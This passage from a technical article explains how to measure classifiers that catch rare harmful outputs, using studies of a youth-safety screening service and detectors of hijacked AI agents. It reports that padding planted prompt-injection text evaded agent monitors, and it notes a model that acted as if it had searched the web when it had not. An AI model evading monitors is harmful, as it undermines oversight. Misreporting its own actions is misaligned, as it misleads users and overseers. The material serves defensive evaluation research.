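In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a service that screens messages for platforms with young users. The test had 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian, about half of them harmful. In English, the service flagged 84.9% to 94.1% of harmful cases in each category and 0% to 4.3% of benign ones.

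Tuzhykov reports precision on the balanced test and also at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. The last three columns below are cautious lower figures, which combine the lower end of the confidence interval for recall with the upper end for the false-positive rate:

| Category | Balanced test | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 100% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Recruitment of money mules | 98.2% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
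| Social engineering | 95.7% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 100% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 100% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 98.1% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

Three categories had no false positives, but each had fewer than 120 benign English cases, so the data are still consistent with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If 0.01% of outputs are harmful, as in the running example, the same cautious calculation gives a precision of about 0.2% for payment fraud.

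Most of the benign cases were hard negatives, such as a bank's genuine warning or a harmful message with the harmful part edited out. The service flagged 5.8% of the edited messages and 1.3% of other legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. Tuzhykov concludes that the precision figures understate precision on ordinary traffic but overstate it on a platform where most messages are about money, dating or games.

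The mix of harmful examples matters too. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators but 63.6% of reports by third parties about ongoing harm, which Tuzhykov sent without the special settings that the service offers for reports. Recall was 93.6% on cases written by Anthropic's Claude and 67.9% on the few written by Alibaba's Qwen, a model family that contributed only this small control set. With just 28 harmful cases from Qwen, the second figure is imprecise, but recall on human-written messages could also be lower than the headline results. (The company that funded the study was working for the vendor, which had no editorial control.)

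### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

Reweighting also can't help when a classifier loses its ability to rank. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medicine) and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. A neural network that processes the sequence of tool calls had a total AUC of 0.936 on familiar tools. In the unseen domains it fell to between 0.639 and 0.736, below that of a simple detector that ignores tool names.

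This happened partly because the network represents every unknown tool by the same input, which never occurred in training. As Abbasi and colleagues hid more tool names in the test data, the detectors' ranking reversed once about half of the tools were unknown. When they also hid some tool names during training, the network's total AUC in the unseen domains rose to between 0.747 and 0.870, without reducing its performance on familiar tools. The network still scored below the simple detector in every unseen domain.

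They then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recordings of real agent runs. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance, with total AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A detector based on the words in each session reached 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but only 0.52 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo.

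The words it relied on were side effects of how each benchmark was made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary AgentDrift sessions and 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a rule that checks for five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions has a total AUC of 0.998. A near-perfect score on either benchmark may therefore reflect the benchmark's templates more than an ability to detect hijacked agents.

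AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better on AgentDojo than on AgentDrift. It asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, and it was not trained on either benchmark. With an open Llama model, its total AUC on AgentDojo was 0.930, but its standard decision rule flagged 17% of benign sessions, which gave a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may overstate its performance.

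### Why a fixed threshold stops working

A threshold's false-positive rate in use may be very different from its rate in testing. At the same threshold, the detector that combined tools and behavior flagged between 12% and 32% of benign sessions in domains from its training data, and between 50% and 72% in new domains.

A threshold can stop working in a new domain even when the detector still ranks examples well. Another detector converts each step of a session into numbers that represent the step's meaning, so unfamiliar tools affect it less. Its total AUC stayed above 0.90 in all five unseen domains. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% in the original test to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of them, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

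Software updates can have a similar effect. During Tuzhykov's study, Tuteliq released a new version that changed how the service passes requests to its model. On 443 cases sent in the same form before and after the update, recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3%. The false-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 3.1%, a difference of two benign cases. An operator would have seen more flags even if the messages had stayed the same.

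A fixed-length review queue avoids some of these problems. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the queue stays the same, whereas a fixed threshold flags many more outputs. But a fixed-length queue doesn't help if the classifier becomes worse at ranking outputs. Abbasi and colleagues tried something similar, using 200 unlabeled sessions from each new domain to reset thresholds and restore the original alert rate. For the neural network, recall then fell to between 12% and 27% at an assumed attack rate of 2%.

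Suppose that classifier A's 1,000 highest-scored benign outputs are all hard negatives, and that a news event triples their number for a day. With its usual fixed threshold, A now flags about 2,890 outputs instead of 1,000. These still include 57 harmful outputs, but reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the flags find only 20. They also find 20 if they read a fixed queue of the 1,000 highest-scored outputs. With the fixed threshold, the jump in flags reveals the problem, and an operator who can bring in more reviewers can find the other harmful outputs. With the fixed queue, the number of reviews and the false-positive rate hardly change, so the operator has to watch the score of the thousandth output, which rises, and precision, which falls from 5.7% to 2.0%.

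Precision can also fall because harmful outputs have become rarer. To remove this effect, Siblini and colleagues suggest recomputing each period's precision at one fixed prevalence, such as the historical average. If the number of harmful outputs halves and nothing else changes, A's precision at its usual threshold drops from 5.7% to 2.9%, but its precision recomputed for a prevalence of 0.01% is still 5.7%. If hard negatives triple instead, both figures drop to 2.0%. The calculation needs an estimate of prevalence for each period. Reviewers who read only the queue cannot provide one, because they never see the harmful outputs that the classifier didn't flag.

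## How can a classifier be measured when few harmful outputs are known?

The simplest way to estimate recall is to label randomly chosen outputs and check what fraction of the harmful ones the classifier flagged. If 0.01% of outputs are harmful, finding 50 of them this way requires labeling about 500,000 outputs. A team that can read 1,000 outputs a day would need 500 days, with no time left to review flagged outputs.

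Even 50 harmful outputs give only a rough estimate of recall. If the classifier caught 40 of them, the 95% interval for recall runs from 67% to 89%. (This is a Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small counts than the usual two standard errors either way.) Benign outputs are plentiful, but even if the classifier flagged none of 3,000, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples.

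Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general formula for random labeling:

variance of estimated recall ≈ recall × (1 − recall) / (labels × prevalence)

A random sample large enough to measure accuracy can be far too small to measure recall, because every output in the sample helps estimate accuracy but only the few harmful ones help estimate recall. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with image categories that make up about 0.1% of a dataset. Even with 50,000 labeled images, the standard error of a classifier's F1 score was about 0.055.

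### Intervals for recall at budget and partial AUC

An operator can find the day's cutoff score without any labels, because it depends only on the classifier's scores and the number of outputs reviewers can check. If 28 of 50 known harmful outputs score above the cutoff, estimated recall at that review budget is 56%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 42% to 69%. This interval is valid only if the 50 are a random sample of all harmful outputs.

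Setting the cutoff with a small test set adds more error. With 10,000 benign test outputs, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to the tenth-highest benign score. The true false-positive rate at that score could be from 0.05% to 0.17%. For classifier A, which puts about 57 of the day's 100 harmful outputs in the queue, recall is 29% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one.

No equally simple formula gives an interval for partial AUC, so researchers usually use the *bootstrap*. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recompute the measure. They do this perhaps 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. They should draw harmful and benign outputs separately so that each new set has as many of each as the original.

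Classifier A's partial AUC can be measured up to a false positive rate of 0.1% and divided by that limit. In a test with 50 harmful and 10,000 benign outputs, the standard error of the result is about 0.05 from the harmful outputs alone and 0.1 from the benign ones alone. An estimate of 0.30 could therefore be off by 0.2. Using a million benign outputs would reduce the error from the benign outputs to about 0.01. The bootstrap also tends to underestimate the error when the result depends on only the ten highest-scoring benign outputs, because resampling cannot produce a benign output that scores higher than all those in the test.

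Related outputs have to be resampled as a group. Suppose 50 harmful outputs come from ten users who each repeated one request five times, and the classifier catches either all five or none. Catching 40 of the 50 outputs then means catching eight of ten distinct requests, and the interval for the share caught widens from 67–89% to 49–94%. Abbasi and colleagues had 2,686 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo but resampled the 117 groups of runs that shared a user task, rather than individual runs. They label a result borderline if the conclusion depends on which unit they resample.

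A comparison of two classifiers should use the same outputs for both in each resample. Only harms that exactly one classifier catches affect the difference in recall. If a new version catches eight harms that the old one missed and misses three that the old one caught, the improvement could easily be due to chance, however many harms both caught.

### When only reviewed outputs get labels

Most services label only the outputs their reviewers read, so every known harmful output is one the classifier flagged. Classifier A's recall therefore appears to be 100% when it is 57%. The other 43 harmful outputs a day are among the 999,000 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would contain about 0.4 harmful ones on average, and about two samples in three would contain none. But a sample with no harmful outputs is compatible with as many as 300 missed a day, which would put recall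 at 16%.

These labels also favor the classifier that produced them. Suppose a new classifier finds 47 of the 57 harms that A found and 20 that A missed. It finds 67 harms in total, but on the old labels its recall is 82% and A's is 100%.

An operator can fix this comparison by having people read both queues. They only need to label the outputs that one classifier selected and the other didn't, because outputs in both queues add equally to each classifier's count. The operator doesn't need to know the total number of harms either, because finding 67 harms instead of 57 means 18% higher recall whether the day had 100 harms or 1,000. Estimating recall itself still requires labels from outside the queues.

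### Sampling by score

Labels outside the queue go further if people read more of the outputs that are likely to be harmful. The operator divides the ranking into score bands, labels a larger share of the higher bands, and gives each harm found a weight:

weight = 1 / (chance of choosing that output for labeling)

The weights of all the harmful outputs found add up to an estimate of the total number of harmful outputs. Estimated recall is the sum of the weights of the flagged ones divided by that total.

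Classifier D spreads all 100 harmful outputs evenly through its top 5,000 places, so reviewers find 20 in the queue of 1,000. If people also label a random 1,000 of the next 4,000 outputs, they find about 20 more. Each of these counts as 4 because only a quarter of those outputs were labeled. The estimated total is therefore 20 + 80 = 100, and estimated recall is 20%. If people instead spread the same 1,000 labels over all unflagged outputs, they would find an average of 0.08 harmful outputs.

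However, if people label 1,000 of the other 995,000 outputs and find one harm, its weight is 995, and estimated recall drops from 20% to 1.8%. If they find none, the 995,000 outputs could still contain about 3,000 harms. A precise estimate therefore requires good reason to believe that the lowest band contains almost no harm.

*Importance sampling* gives each output its own chance of selection instead of using a few bands. For recall, the formula that Poms and colleagues use makes the ideal chance proportional to

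√(chance of harm) × (1 − recall) for a flagged output, and √(chance of harm) × recall for an unflagged one.

How much this saves depends on where the missed harms are. The table gives the number of labels needed to estimate recall with a standard error of 5 percentage points, if the true chance of harm at each score were already known:

| | Classifier A | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | 980,000 | 640,000 |
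| Ideal sampling by score | 540,000 | 2,000 |

For D, sampling by score reduces the labeling by a factor of about 300. For A, it reduces the labeling by less than half, because 40 harmful outputs are spread evenly through nearly a million low-scored outputs and the score can't be used to locate them. A second classifier that uses different information might help find them.

Neither the chance of harm nor recall is known in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein use *adaptive importance sampling*. They start with estimates based on the classifier's scores, use them to choose a small batch to label, and update them with the new labels before choosing the next batch. Each label keeps a weight based on the chance of selection at the time, so labels from early batches can still be used.

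They tested this on seven datasets, including one with 3,381 negatives for each positive. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint lowest error in estimating F1 on six of the seven. On a dataset with 1,075 negatives per positive, random labeling and sampling score bands in proportion to their size both had at least ten times the mean squared error of the importance-sampling methods. The result for score bands shows that the gain comes from oversampling the high bands.

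The estimate converges to the true value only if every output that could affect it has some chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest making a fixed share of the selections at random when the labels may later be used to estimate other measures. If that share is 10%, no output's weight can exceed ten times its weight under random labeling. The confidence intervals rely on large-sample theory, so they can be far too narrow if nobody has yet found a harmful output with a large weight.

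Poms and colleagues deliberately break this condition. They restrict the first batches to the highest-scored examples, where they expect to find most positives, and widen the range in each round. This introduces a small bias but greatly reduces the variance. On ImageNet, a large image collection, they estimated F1 with up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. Labeling only the highest-scored examples, without widening the range, overestimated F1 because it missed false negatives.

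The restriction would greatly overstate recall for classifier A. After five rounds and 310 labels, the range would cover the top 18,000 outputs, which contain about 61 of the 100 harms. Estimated recall would approach 93%, compared with a true recall of 57%, and the interval would not reflect this error.

### Planted and synthetic harms

Developers can also insert known harmful outputs into the traffic and count how many reach the review queue. If 40 of 50 do, estimated recall is 80%. This method doesn't require labeling a random sample, but the inserted outputs must be as hard to detect as natural ones and include the same kinds of harm in the same proportions.

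Synthetic harms may be easier to detect than real ones. In Tuzhykov's test of a commercial safety service, recall was much lower on the few test cases generated by one model family. The labels of synthetic cases also need checking. Tuzhykov asked Gemini to rewrite harmful messages to make them harmless, but a language-model judge labeled 38 of the first 71 as still containing the harm. He then changed the instructions and regenerated those cases.

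*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gets harmful outputs closer to natural ones by sampling from a less safe version of the model. Each harmful output gets a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the less safe one. The average weight, counting benign outputs as zero, estimates how often the real model would respond harmfully to a given prompt. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%.

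Evaluators could use the same weights to estimate a classifier's recall on these outputs. They would need a representative set of prompts, access to the model's probabilities, and an unsafe version of the model that can produce every harmful output the real one can. They would also need a very accurate judge of harm. If the judge mislabels 0.1% of benign outputs as harmful, the measured rate of harmful outputs would be about 0.11% when the true rate is 0.01%.

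### Estimating how many harms there should be

An operator who could estimate the total number of harmful outputs without using the classifier could estimate recall by dividing the number the classifier found by that total. Recent work on rare model behavior makes such estimates, but so far with large errors.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe one approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They take real conversations with an earlier model, have a new model write the next reply, and use a language model to count each kind of misbehavior. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000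 turns, while the actual rate was 35.2.

Forecasts that can be off by a factor of five are too imprecise for estimating recall. If reviewers find 57 harms and the forecast is 100, the true total could be anywhere from 57 to 500, so recall could be between 11% and 100%. The forecasts are more useful for comparing models. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly.

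Williams and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They propose oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for it, but have not yet tested this approach. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem without access to a model's internals, and estimates how often prompts trigger extreme resource use. Its estimates apply to a chosen reference distribution of prompts, which may differ from live traffic.

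In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small test. They estimate the probability p that the model responds to each test prompt with a particular harm, then convert it to −log(−log p). Among the highest-risk prompts, this value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

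In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This forecasting method assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution, and that developers already know which behavior to look for. It is better suited to deciding whether a harm is likely to occur at all than to calculating recall.

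### Harmful outputs among the "benign" examples

Developers often treat unlabeled traffic as benign, since 99.99% of it is. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average. A good classifier gives that output a high score, which looks like a serious false alarm because the output is treated as benign.

Total AUC is barely affected. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, prove a result that amounts to

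measured AUC = (1 − prevalence) × true AUC + prevalence / 2.

A random unlabeled output is usually benign, and when it is harmful, a known harm outscores it half the time. Counting unlabeled outputs as benign would therefore change A's total AUC only from 0.80 to 0.79997. Even many wrong labels would leave the classifiers in the same order. For example, if 30% of the "harmful" labels and 10% of the "benign" ones were wrong, a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.74, but a classifier with a higher true AUC would still score higher. This assumes that the wrongly labeled outputs are a random sample of their true class, which is not the case when harms are known only from a review queue.

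Top-weighted measures have no such protection. The P-norm push penalizes each output treated as benign by the number of known harms ranked below it, raised to a power p. At p = 4, a hidden harm that outscores 90 of 100 known harms adds 90⁴, or about 66 million, times as much to the penalty as a benign output that outscores one. At p = 1, equivalent to total AUC, it adds only 90 times as much. As a classifier improves, genuine benign outputs move down the ranking, and hidden harms make up a growing share of the penalty. Once every harmful output ranks above every benign one, hidden harms account for the entire penalty, so further training only makes the classifier give harmful outputs lower scores.

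Partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 0.1% is also vulnerable, since it depends on only ten examples in a sample of 10,000. If one hidden harm ranks in the middle of the known ones, a perfect classifier's partial AUC, divided by its limit, falls from 1 to 0.95. The hidden harms in a full day of unlabeled traffic would have the same effect on a perfect classifier, but would lower A's value only from 0.30 to 0.28. At this prevalence, the greater danger in a small test is that the sample happens to contain several hidden harms.

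Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data*, correct partial AUC by subtracting the expected contribution of the hidden harms. They first correct the false-positive rate at each threshold:

FPR = (share of unlabeled outputs flagged − prevalence × TPR) / (1 − prevalence)

For A's queue, this is (0.1% − 0.01% × 0.566) / 0.9999, or 0.094%, which matches the true rate. They then remove the pairs in which a hidden harmful output takes the place of a benign one. The corrected measure can also be used as a training objective, and they report good results compared with existing methods on ten public datasets.

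The correction requires an estimate of prevalence and a random sample of harms. If the known harms come only from A's queue, the formula uses a recall of 100% instead of 57%. The resulting false-positive rate, 0.090%, is still close to the true rate, but the recall estimate is far too high.

Xie and colleagues do the opposite of the push, giving less weight in training to the pairs with the largest errors because these are the most likely to involve wrong labels. Both approaches can be reasonable, since a high-scored "benign" output may be either a hard negative that the classifier needs to learn from or a harm that nobody has labeled. The best way to find out which is to have people read these outputs before training.

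### Kinds of harm that nobody has seen before

Estimates based on known harms assume that future harms will resemble them. If a new kind of harm appears, recall on the old kinds doesn't measure how many of the new ones the classifier will catch. The AgentDrift detectors that did no better than chance on attacks from AgentDojo are one example.

Even a small change to a known harm can cause a classifier to miss it. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that attackers had planted in each hijacked session. Recall fell from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for another, because both had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. They did not test whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

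Developers can roughly estimate how well a classifier will catch new kinds of harm by leaving one known kind out of the training data and testing on it, then repeating this for each kind. If recall averages 80% on the kinds included in training and 30% on the omitted ones, 30% is the better guide to recall on new kinds. It could still be too high, since developers can only leave out kinds they have thought of.

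A random sample of harms also gives a rough idea of how common unseen kinds are. According to an estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the share of all harms that belong to kinds missing from the sample roughly equals the share of sampled harms that are the only one of their kind. If 5 of 50 sampled harms are the only one of their kind, about 10% of all harms belong to unseen kinds. The estimate depends on how finely people divide harms into kinds, and it doesn't indicate whether the classifier would catch the unseen ones.

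To find new kinds of harm, reviewers have to look outside the queue. If a tenth of the outputs they review are chosen at random, they read 3,000 random outputs in a month. A new kind of harm would have to occur in 0.1% of outputs, or 1,000 a day, to have a 95% chance of appearing in that sample. That is ten times the daily total of all known harms in the running example.

Automated audits can cover far more traffic. Williams and colleagues searched their simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, and expected to detect those that occur in as few as about 0.003% of outputs, or 30 a day in the running example. Their audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. But this is only one success, and the behavior was fairly common. An audit can also miss a harm that the auditing model doesn't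 recognize.
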